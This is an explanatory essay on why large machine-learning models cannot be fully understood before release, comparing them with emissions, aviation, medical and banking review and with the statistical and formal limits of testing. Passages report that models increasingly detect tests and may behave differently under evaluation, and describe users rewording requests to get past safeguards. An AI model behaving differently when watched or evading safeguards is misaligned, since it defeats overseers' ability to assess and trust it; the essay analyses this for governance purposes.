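# Why the inability to understand machine-learning models before release is a separate problem for AI governance

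## Learned models and the two reasons they are opaque before release

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. People choose a goal and collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on the examples. The resulting program is called a learned model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on learned models, and so do many programs that analyze X-rays or score credit applicants.

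Governments often control risky products by having somebody examine them before sale and vouch for what they will do. Nobody can fully do this for a large learned model, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together, and even the company that trained it cannot work out that behaviour by inspecting them. The company also keeps much of what it does know secret, as intellectual property. These two obstacles have different remedies, and whether they amount to a separate governance problem depends largely on distinguishing between them.

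### How training produces rules that nobody wrote

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) contrasts machine learning with conventional programming, in which a person writes the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, a person writes a learning algorithm, which produces the rules by working through data. People still choose the data, the structure of the model and the objective, which measures how badly the model is doing. For a model that handles text, the starting objective usually measures how badly it predicts missing words from the words around them.

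A single step of training goes like this. The model receives an example and produces an answer, and the algorithm computes the error, L. For each weight w, the algorithm then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w_new = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training then moves to the next example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, reports that training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second phase, developers train the model further on chosen material and reward or penalise its outputs. They typically alternate between adjusting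 the model and testing it until they get the results they want.

This loop reduces error, and it does not favour weights that a person could follow over tangled ones that make the same errors. A developer who wrote the update rule above can therefore understand it completely and still be unable to explain what it produced. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on the use of opaque methods in astronomy, cites the philosopher Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns.

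### One loan decision, two models

Size makes most of the difference, and Hadfield and Clark have a good example of a learned model that is small enough to read. A lender has records of past borrowers' age, gender and credit score, and wants to predict whether a new applicant will repay. It runs a linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to the records. The result has three coefficients and a constant. With numbers invented for illustration, it might be:

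probability of repaying = 0.05 + 0.002 × age + 0.03 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + 0.001 × credit score

A 40-year-old woman with a score of 700 gets 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.70 = 0.86. A man who is otherwise identical gets 0.83. Training chose all four numbers, so nobody wrote this rule either, but a reviewer can understand and challenge it. The formula favours women by three percentage points in every case, and if the law forbids that, somebody can delete the gender term. Gender may still have an effect through credit score, but the reviewer knows where to look because only two other terms remain. The reviewer can also see, without testing the model on any customers, that it gives an 80-year-old woman with a score of 850 an impossible probability of 1.09. She can even prove that no future applicant will get less than 0.386, provided ages run from 18 to 100 and scores from 300 to 850.

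A neural network given the same job feeds the three facts about the applicant into a layer of small units, or "neurons". Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function (turning negative sums into zero, for example) and passes the result to the next layer. Because of the nonlinear functions, the effect of any one weight depends on which neurons are active, which in turn depends on the applicant and on the weights in earlier layers. No weight stands for "being a woman is worth three points", because gender might add three points for one applicant and subtract ten for another.

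A patient person could still trace all this in a model with a few dozen weights. A model that uses three facts about a borrower wouldn't need billions of weights, but the large language models that Hadfield and Clark have in mind have billions or even trillions. Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second would take over 3,000 years, and the reader would learn very little about lending. Correcting the model is harder too, because there is no term to delete. The developer has to train it again and check whether the change worked.

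Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards, which suggests that the lender should have used the formula. Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. Her argument seems right where an interpretable model does the job about as well, since the developer has then chosen opacity and a regulator could refuse to accept that choice. The argument helps less with a general-purpose model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions, because nobody yet has an interpretable substitute of similar ability.

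### Secrecy and complexity

Opacity from complexity means that people cannot explain or predict a model's behaviour even with everything about it in hand. Opacity from secrecy means that they cannot examine the model because its owner withholds it, or withholds information about it. The distinction descends from Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 identified three forms of opacity in machine learning:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state keeps the workings to itself. Disclosure is the remedy.
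- **Technical illiteracy.** The workings are available, but the person looking at them lacks the training to follow them. An expert can help.
- **Scale and complexity.** The model is too large and too intricate for anyone to follow, and neither disclosure nor an expert is enough.

Lack of skill and excessive scale are harder to separate than the list suggests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that some people who are competent to understand a model in principle still cannot do so in practice, because it has too many weights to examine fully. Lack of skill is a real difficulty for an understaffed public agency, but money can mostly fix it, so secrecy and complexity are the two reasons that matter most here.

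The terms for opacity are not settled, which can confuse readers who move between law and computer science. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman also distinguishes three types, which *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) sets out. But his "complexity opacity" covers systems that a specialist could explain to a judge, so it is close to Burrell's technical illiteracy. He calls the opacity inherent in some deep learning "natural opacity".

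Either obstacle can occur without the other. If the lender locks its four-number formula in a safe, the formula is opaque only because it is secret, and opening the safe would make it understandable. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a real example. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if given access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the reverse case. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what led to a particular output.

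The most capable commercial models are usually opaque for both reasons. The developer faces only the complexity, but a regulator also faces the secrecy, and so cannot use even the partial methods that the developer has. Disclosure therefore helps but is not sufficient. Rost argues that opacity changes in kind as models become more capable than their overseers, until disclosure stops working as a remedy. Rost offers this as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements. The weaker claim, that disclosing a model's weights does not make them understandable, already follows from how models are trained.

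### What a reviewer would have to understand

"Understanding" a model could mean at least three things, and they demand very different amounts of knowledge.

A reviewer might want to explain one output, such as why the model turned down a particular applicant. With the formula, she can read off the contribution of each term. If the model is a network, she can change the inputs one at a time and see how the output changes, or fit a simpler model that approximates the network near this case. The resulting explanation may help the applicant, but it covers only one case, after the decision has been made, and may be a poor guide to the next.

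Another aim might be to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. This is usually done with a behavioural test, which judges the model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. If the model gets 95% of a fair sample right, it will probably get about 95% right on further cases of the same sort. That result may not hold for other sorts of cases. Hadfield and Clark stress that people put general-purpose models to uses their designers never contemplated, so the designers cannot test for every use.

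The hardest aim is to rule a behaviour out, for instance to show that no request will get usable instructions for a nerve agent from the model. This is a claim about every possible input, and a reviewer cannot test them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 different strings of 20 words. With the loan formula, she could reason from the structure instead of testing every input, which is how she knew that nobody could score below 0.386. She has no comparable shortcut for a network with billions of weights.

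The reviewer also has to say whether she is ruling out a capability, which is what a model can do when well prompted and equipped, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do when more than one action is open to it. She can rule out a capability only if she is confident that no better prompt or tool would bring it out. For a propensity, she must be confident that no situation would trigger it.

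This order of difficulty does not always hold. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to explain any of its moves. But ruling out a behavior is still the hardest of the three, because a single counterexample is enough to prove the claim wrong.

The understanding needed to approve a model before release depends on how severe the possible harm is. Prediction may be enough for small harms, since a lender or its regulator can accept a known rate of mistaken refusals. For severe harms, an approver needs a trustworthy upper limit on how often the harm can happen, including in uses nobody has tried yet, though not proof that it is impossible. Suppose a model holds a hundred million conversations a day and does something dangerous in one out of every million. That would happen a hundred times a day, yet a test of ten thousand similar conversations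 would miss it about 99 times in 100. Hadfield and Clark judge that predicting and constraining AI behaviour calls for "novel methods that largely do not yet exist".

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used to sort its tests by whether they could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. In its 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, it wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model has passed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so the company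 had to rely on trends and its own staff's impressions. It applied strong safeguards anyway, including classifiers, which are programs that try to recognise dangerous requests. That is sensible, but somebody now has to establish that the classifiers will work.

### Which "before"?

All of this concerns examination before release, and a model passes through several stages at which someone could carry it out.

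During training, developers save successive versions of the model, called snapshots, and may keep variants without safeguards for testing. The company's own staff then use the model in their work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal stage as the one in which the system performs tasks and generates value, but only inside the organisation that built it. Staff may use versions with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer gets, including permission to change code or launch training runs.

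Release means making the model available outside the company. A limited release gives access to a few selected partners, while a general release gives it to anybody, or anybody who pays. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The most important distinction among them is probably between hosting a model and letting people download it, because the provider can't recall downloaded weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group on a hosted service, partly because the provider can still update or withdraw the model if problems appear.

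Early signs in the training of Claude Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, a step it had never taken before. Internal use of an early version began on February 24, 2026. The model turned out to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that staff had been using versions of the model for more than a month by the time the system card appeared, and that the worst behaviour came to light in that period, after the 24-hour review. Anthropic split the release of a later model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some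 of them lifted, went to a few trusted partners.

A rule that requires examination "before deployment" is ambiguous unless it specifies which stage counts as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined over 20 legal texts and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the European Union's phrase "placing on the market" does not naturally suggest a company's use of its own system, though a lawyer could arguably interpret it to include that. Kwon and Casper raise another problem, which better drafting may not fix. Staff may gradually move from experimenting with a model to relying on it while the company keeps retraining it and connecting it to other systems, so deployment may not happen on any particular day.

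The stage at which a model is reviewed also affects which kind of opacity a reviewer meets. Outsiders know least during training and internal use, when, as Kwon and Casper observe, there are no user reports, independent researchers or journalists to reveal anything that the company does not. Release lifts some of that secrecy, but only after an approver would have had to decide. The model's complexity makes it hard to understand from the end of training onwards, for the company as well as for outsiders.

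## Comparison with ordinary software and other products approved before sale

Ordinary software is also hard to review. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, notes that it has far more defects than other engineered products, and an expensive car can run on 100 million lines of code, more than anyone will read in full. Reviewers rarely need to read it all, because engineers have developed ways to find the relevant part, check it, and work out what else it affects. The table compares six of these aids with what a reviewer of a large learned model has instead.

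| Aid | Ordinary software | Large learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A document stating what the program must do with each kind of input | A training objective, a mass of examples, and perhaps a description of the behaviour the developer hopes for |
| Readable source | Instructions that people wrote, with names and comments | Readable code for running the model, plus billions of unlabelled weights that determine what it does |
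| Separable parts | Modules with stated inputs and outputs, which a reviewer can test one at a time | Layers and neurons, many of which take part in unrelated tasks |
| Trace from requirement to code | Each requirement leads to particular lines, and each line leads back to a requirement | No known set of weights corresponds to "refuse to help with weapons" |
| Coverage measures | The share of lines and decisions that the tests have exercised | A handful of inputs exercises all the code, so a perfect score means little |
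| Local fix | Edit the faulty lines and retest whatever depends on them | Retrain the model or add a filter, then retest everything |

Many real programs don't meet the standard in the middle column. Specifications go out of date, and old code develops tangled parts that its own programmers are afraid to change. But a company that wants a modular, traceable program can pay for one, whereas no developer currently knows how to build a capable chatbot to that standard.

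A payroll program's specification might state that hours above 40 a week earn one and a half times the normal rate, so anybody can work out that 46 hours should earn 49 hours' pay. A chatbot's developer can also write a specification, and some publish long ones, but it describes what the developer is aiming for, and training only pushes the model's weights in that direction. For many requests, two competent judges would also disagree about whether an answer met the specification.

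Suppose the overtime threshold in a payroll program drops to 38 hours. A programmer edits one line, and a standard tool lists the other parts of the program that use the result, perhaps the tax calculation and the pension report. She retests only those parts. A chatbot developer who wants to correct one unwanted behavior in the model has to retrain it, which can shift every weight a little. The correction may therefore alter unrelated answers, and no tool lists which ones. The developer could instead add a separate filter outside the model, but such a filter is often a learned model itself.

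### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software applied full emission controls only during official tests. Regulators tested new cars on a chassis dynamometer, which holds a car in place while its wheels turn, and the driver followed a published speed profile. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the profiles kept the tests fair and repeatable, but it also let manufacturers know exactly what a test looked like.

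Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out how the software exploited this. The engine's control computer, which Bosch manufactured, contained a block of code with a German name meaning "customer-specific acoustic condition". Its output was a single variable, equal to 1 if the car might be under test and 0 if it could not be. In outline:

1. When the engine started, the program set the variable to 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start met these conditions.
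2. As the car moved, the program tracked time and distance and compared them with pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular test could have covered by that moment.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair at least once, the program set the variable to 0.
4. Code elsewhere in the engine software read the variable and chose between two groups of settings, one clean enough to pass the test and one that Volkswagen preferred for the road.

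On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. A car following the American city test profile covers about 6 km in the first ten minutes, so a car that covers 16 km in that time does not match the profile. By December 2014, the firmware (the installed software) of some Passats checked steering as well as distance, because a car tested in place does not need to be steered. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second ruled out three of the ten test profiles.

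Emissions tests could hardly have revealed any of this, because the cars ran cleanly for as long as a test lasted, so the researchers read the software instead. Bosch's diagrams of the code are not generally public, so they took copies from websites where car enthusiasts trade them, and they got much of the firmware from Volkswagen's repair portal. To detect the device, they wrote a tool that searched for two curve lookups that use the same elapsed time but different curves, and whose results bracket the distance travelled. It analyzed 924 firmware images, averaging under two minutes each, and found the device in 406, though 73 of those had no active test profile. In 247 cases the researchers could also confirm automatically that the variable changed the settings for exhaust recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxides.

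Bosch seems to have written the code for this mechanism, and the car makers switched it on and shaped the curves by filling in constants. Each constant had a name, a documented meaning and a place in a diagram. A learned model also consists mostly of numbers, but that alone can't be what makes it unreadable.

Reading code is not guaranteed to work either. The block had a misleading name, and a reviewer would have had to wonder why engine noise should depend on how far the car had gone. The tool would also miss a device built differently. The one in the Fiat 500X used a timer to keep emissions low for about as long as a test usually takes, and the researchers had to find it by hand. There are mathematical limits to what any such tool can guarantee. Still, once somebody suspected the Volkswagen cars, there was something specific to look for, and the people who found it could explain it to a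 court.

Learned models now present the same difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a model refuses dangerous requests more reliably when it is under test. There is no block of code or named variable for her to find. If the developer gives her white-box access, she could run many inputs that look like tests and many that look like real use, then search the model's internal signals for a pattern that separates the two groups. She would have to check that the pattern doesn't just reflect an incidental difference, such as tidier punctuation in the test questions. She would then raise or lower the signal artificially and see whether the refusals change, which is the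 counterpart of switching Bosch's variable between 0 and 1.

Even if all of this works, she has found only one signal. Bosch's documents included a cross-reference list of the subsystems that used the acoustic condition. She has no such list for the model and cannot show that no other signal does the same job. She may also have to start again with the next version because retraining can rearrange the signals, whereas a single tool could track Volkswagen's device through eight years of firmware.

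Another difference is that somebody decided to put a test detector in those cars, and decisions leave emails, contracts and people who can testify. A model might come to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. Contag and colleagues point out that regulators depend on heavy fines to discourage cheating because tests are so poor at exposing this kind of software. A fine deters deliberate cheating and can push a developer to look harder for test recognition, but it can't ensure that the developer finds it.

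### Aircraft software

Aviation probably has the strictest process for approving software. Under DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for software on board aircraft, developers face stricter demands when a failure could have more severe effects. For the most critical software, the developer writes system requirements, refines them into detailed software requirements, and records which lines of code implement each one and which tests check it. The developer must also justify or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

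Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. At the strictest level, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might permit reverse thrust only if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has overridden the check. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, but four tests are enough. With weight, spinning wheels and no override, the rule should permit reverse thrust. Removing only the weight should block it, and so should stopping only the wheels. Adding the override while the wheels are stopped, with the weight still on, should permit it again. If the tests leave part of the code unexercised, either they are incomplete or the code does something that no requirement calls for. An honest developer would catch a Volkswagen-style branch this way,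 although a dishonest one could justify the branch by inventing a requirement about noise.

Tracing a requirement to its implementation fails for a neural network. An engineer can write "detect the runway" as a requirement, but she cannot identify the weights that implement it or say what a given weight is for. Coverage also loses its value, because the code that runs a network is a short routine of multiplications and additions. One image of a runway may execute every line, and every neuron takes some part in processing it, so a tester can reach complete coverage with a single test and learn almost nothing. She could instead count combinations of active and inactive neurons, but a network of only 1,000 neurons has up to 2^1000 combinations (about 10^301).

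The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, studied the problem with Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, and they published a report in March 2020. One result was a "W-shaped" development process. Engineers usually draw aviation development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. The W adds a second V for learning, in which the developer checks the data, trains the network and verifies it. The developer then installs the network on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again.

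More recently, EASA has asked for evidence that a system performs its intended function within a "declared operational domain", along with controls on how the developer collects, selects and labels data. The agency published its first regulatory proposal along these lines in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

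The approach traces requirements to data instead of code, which seems workable for something like a runway detector. The developer can specify that the detector is for paved runways, in daylight, on a normal approach path, and then collect images that represent those conditions. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable set of conditions to specify.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidently approves machine-learning models even when their weights cannot be interpreted. Rost counts over 1,250 FDA-authorised devices that use AI or machine learning as of early 2025, 76% of them in radiology.

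What makes review possible is the intended use, which the manufacturer has to state. Suppose a program flags possible bleeding in brain scans so that a radiologist looks at those patients first. The company can gather 500 scans from patients who did have bleeding, drawn from the sorts of hospital that will buy the program, and count how many it flags. If it flags 470, it catches 94% of cases, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. A reviewer can judge whether that is good enough for sorting a queue without knowing how the network arrives at its answers. (The numbers are invented, and real authorisations don't always rest on a fresh study. Many manufacturers need only show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.)

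The FDA also allows for retraining by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of the bleeding detector might plan to retrain it on scans from a new brand of scanner, and promise to keep the old version if the new one catches fewer than 92% of cases.

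The process fails for a general-purpose model because there is no statement of intended use. Without one, there is no population of cases to sample, and so no percentage to compare with a pass mark. A change control plan helps little, because the manufacturer has to know roughly which behaviour a change will affect. Rost notes that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, meaning one that produces text or images instead of a score or a label, and takes this as a sign that the next jump in capability may test the system. That may be right, though manufacturers' choices about what to submit could explain some of the absence. The FDA can also order a recall if its judgement turns out to be wrong, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

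### Bank models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to score borrowers and estimate losses, and their supervisors have long worried about models that are wrong or that staff misuse. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its best-known idea is "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who know the subject, did not build the model, and have enough standing to get it changed. In 2018 Burt, Shirrell and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning in *Beyond Explainability*, with separate teams to build, validate and periodically audit each model. But they wrote that there is no point at which anyone can "certify" a model as free from risk.

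On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises. The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It keeps three ways of checking a model: assessing whether the design makes sense ("conceptual soundness"), comparing the outputs with what later happened, and monitoring for deterioration.

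Comparing outputs with events works for any model whose predictions can be checked, whether or not people can understand how it works. Conceptual soundness is harder to assess in a large learned model. A validator can ask why the four-number loan formula has the chance of repayment rise with age at the same rate from 18 to 80, and can reject the formula if the lender has no good answer. The validator can find no such assumption to question in billions of weights. The agencies make some allowance for this in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, where they accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. They also acknowledge that a model's code, data or method may be kept secret from a bank that buys it, but say the bank should still develop an understanding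 of the design.

The agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing answers) from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes as imposing no new requirements. Under the framework, a bank may write down in testable terms what a system is for, what data and accounts it can reach, and when it must stop and ask a person. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the principle that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following program that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

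The OCC has shifted its attention from why a model gives its answers to what a bank lets the model access. This is a sensible response to a system nobody understands, and a bank can act on it because the bank decides which accounts to connect. It is less useful to someone who must approve the model itself before release, when thousands of customers have yet to decide what to connect it to.

### Kroll's objection: review the process

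Kroll would say that this attention to weights is a mistake. People build software for a purpose and judge it fit for that purpose, so a reviewer can ask them what they required, which alternatives they rejected and what evidence convinced them. The reviewer can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. In safety-critical industries, developers assemble such material into an assurance case, a document meant to persuade a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Kroll points out that aircraft are extremely complicated and still come with strong guarantees. He concludes that inscrutability is a choice by whoever controls the system, and that it is malpractice to use inadequate technology and then plead that nobody could understand it.

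Much of this is right. One of his examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because they tend to earn more. A reviewer can reject that model without examining its weights, because dressing well doesn't make someone creditworthy. Similarly, a reviewer can ask a chatbot's developer what data went into it, what was tested, how many failures the developer was prepared to tolerate, and who signed off. If the developer has no answers, the fault lies in its management, and the model's complexity doesn't excuse it.

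Records of a process describe how people made something, but an approver needs to know how it will behave. In aviation, much of the connection between the two comes from the trace and the coverage analysis. The guarantees Kroll admires in aircraft therefore depend partly on steps that nobody can carry out on a large network, so the example counts against him when applied to learned models. He concedes that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism. He proposes experimenting with the system more carefully, gathering new data, and refusing to use it where that isn't enough.

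This is good advice for a lender automating one decision. But Kroll wrote in 2018, when most models in commercial use did one job. Fitness for a purpose is a less helpful test when customers will find the purposes later. Refusing to use a poorly understood model is also a coherent policy, but a regulator who adopted it would still have to say how much evidence of fitness is enough, and would lack the same evidence when deciding whether a developer had met that standard.

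### Medicines and clinical trials

Other critics accept that nobody understands how these models work but deny that this matters. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. Regulators approve drugs because trials show that they work and are acceptably safe. On this view, it is hard to see why a machine-learning model should have to meet a higher standard.

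A drug trial justifies a prediction about future patients because they will resemble the patients in the trial and take the same compound for the same condition. Whether a model test can justify a similar prediction depends on how closely the model and its uses after release match those tested.

Of the things that approval before sale relies on, a fixed product is the easiest to reproduce for machine-learning models. Two copies of a model's weights are more alike than two tablets of a drug from the same batch. But developers replace their models every few months, and what customers use also includes hidden instructions, connected tools and safeguards, any of which can change the behaviour. A regulator could require new tests after each change, which would be expensive but possible in principle.

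A general-purpose model's use is harder to define than a drug's, because people ask the model for anything they can put into words. A drug's label names a condition and a dose. Doctors also prescribe drugs for conditions not on the label, but the patient still gets a known compound at a dose near those tested in trials.

This leaves testers with no population to sample. Records of how customers used the previous model are a fair guide to ordinary requests, but a poor guide to what people will try because the new model is better, or to what users will do if they keep rewording requests to get past the safeguards. Drug trials don't have to allow for someone searching millions of patients for the one the drug will harm most.

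If a model can tell that it is being tested, its results are even weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. Patients in a drug trial may take their tablets more reliably than other patients do, which can make the drug look more effective than it is in ordinary use, but its chemistry is the same in both settings. A model that responds differently under test can produce misleading results even on a perfectly representative set of questions.

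Trials also miss rare side effects. Regulators accept this because the injuries usually occur one patient at a time, doctors report them, and the regulator can change the label or withdraw the drug. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, there would be no such chance to correct the mistake, since the first report might come after thousands of deaths.

London's argument seems sound for medical AI, which was his subject. The FDA's experience with radiology programs supports it, because each program has a stated use and a population that a manufacturer can sample. The argument also applies to other narrow models, and perhaps to narrow products built on general models, such as one that a hospital restricts to summarising discharge letters. But it does not extend to the release of the general model itself, especially for rare and severe harms.

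These comparisons identify where an established practice no longer works, and therefore which evidence a regulator has to do without, but they do not measure the danger. Whether people can understand software does not determine how much harm it does. Volkswagen's cheating went on for at least six years in code that an outsider with a copy could follow, while a model that recommends films may be opaque to everyone and hurt nobody. The size of the risk depends on what a particular model can do, how often it does it, and how much of that the available tests would catch.

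## What theory says testing and inspection can prove

A model that passes 10,000 tests may still fail in ways too rare to show up in them, but simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often those failures happen.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and the tester draws n requests at random from those that people really make. The chance that the model handles all n correctly is (1 − p)^n. The tester can then look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

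(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n tests would produce no failures less than one time in twenty.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 uses. For a model that handles 10 million requests a day, that still allows 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and there could still be ten failures a day. If one of those 3 million tests fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure, to reach the same bound.

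Somebody also has to judge the answers. At a minute each, 3 million answers would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A developer could use another learned model to grade them, but a grader that misses half of the failures doubles the upper bound on the failure rate.

The same arithmetic applies to light bulbs and pacemakers. It works only if the tests are independent of each other and drawn from real use, and both conditions are hard to meet for a chatbot.

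A tester might write 100 questions and word each one 100 ways, making 10,000 tests. If the model tends to treat all the wordings of a question alike, those tests give her little more information than 100 would. Her bound on the failure rate is then closer to 3 in 100 than to 3 in 10,000.

Tests that leave out part of real use cause a bigger problem. Suppose that 1% of real requests are in languages that the testers don't speak, so none of the 10,000 tests covers them. For all the tester knows, the model fails on every one of these requests. The bound for use as a whole becomes:

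0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103

That allows about 103,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. More tests of the same sort barely help, because even a billion of them would not rule out the 100,000 possible failures in the untested languages.

A tester can include a higher proportion of dangerous requests than real users send. This is a good way to find failures, but the failure rate she measures applies to her mix of requests, not to the mix real users will send.

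The bound is also an average, and people who want a model to fail don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, someone who sends 1,000 automated variants an hour can expect to find it in about six weeks, and sooner if he learns from the refusals. Once he posts it online, it is no longer rare because other people can copy it.

### What formal verification proves

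Nobody can test a chatbot on every possible input, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata (2026)* points out that choosing queries more cleverly doesn't guarantee that fewer will be enough. Any method that only queries a model, and never certifies a bad one, must in the worst case try every input, because the model might fail on any input it skips.

Formal verification avoids the problem by reasoning about many inputs at once, which requires the network's weights. It proves mathematically that a network meets an exact condition for every input in an exactly defined set. For example, it might prove that changing an applicant's gender never changes a lender's network's decision for anyone aged 30 to 40 with a credit score between 650 and 700.

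Verification tools often start by working out ranges. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − 3y + 1, where x and y are both between 0 and 1, and replaces negative results with zero. The sum must lie between −2 and 3, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. The tool feeds such ranges through the network layer by layer. If every value in the final range meets the condition, the tool has proved it for infinitely many inputs.

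The final range is often too wide to prove anything, because this method doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. For example, if two neurons both output x, and x is between 0 and 1, the difference between them is always 0, but a tool that tracks only each neuron's range will calculate a range of −1 to 1 for the difference.

The tool can get a tighter answer by splitting the problem into cases. A neuron of this type either outputs zero or passes its sum along unchanged, and each case follows a straight-line formula that is easy to analyse. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2^k. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

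Good tools can rule out most of the cases without examining them individually, and they have improved a lot. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, so it has up to 2^300 cases (about 10^90). When researchers first tested these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

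The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the winning tool proved all 18 of the properties set for it. But each property concerns slight changes to the pixels of one picture. A proof that slight changes won't make the network mislabel a particular photo of a dog doesn't apply to other photos.

Transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, are harder to verify. One benchmark used two image-classifying transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, which its designers had shrunk to make verification feasible. In each of 200 cases, the tools had to prove that an image's label would stay the same if every pixel value changed by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255. The winner proved 123. Another tool claimed to prove all 200, but a false claim might have gone unnoticed because the designers had removed most of the cases with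 counterexamples. A chatbot with a hundred billion weights is more than a million times larger than either of these networks.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models (2026)* suggests that progress will eventually make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights. That may be right, given how quickly the time needed to verify the aircraft networks fell from days to minutes. People would still have to decide which properties to verify.

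### No formal specification of "harmful"

A verification tool needs a condition that it can compute, such as whether a label stays the same. It can't compute whether an answer is harmful, because that depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a sedative and get the same correct answer.

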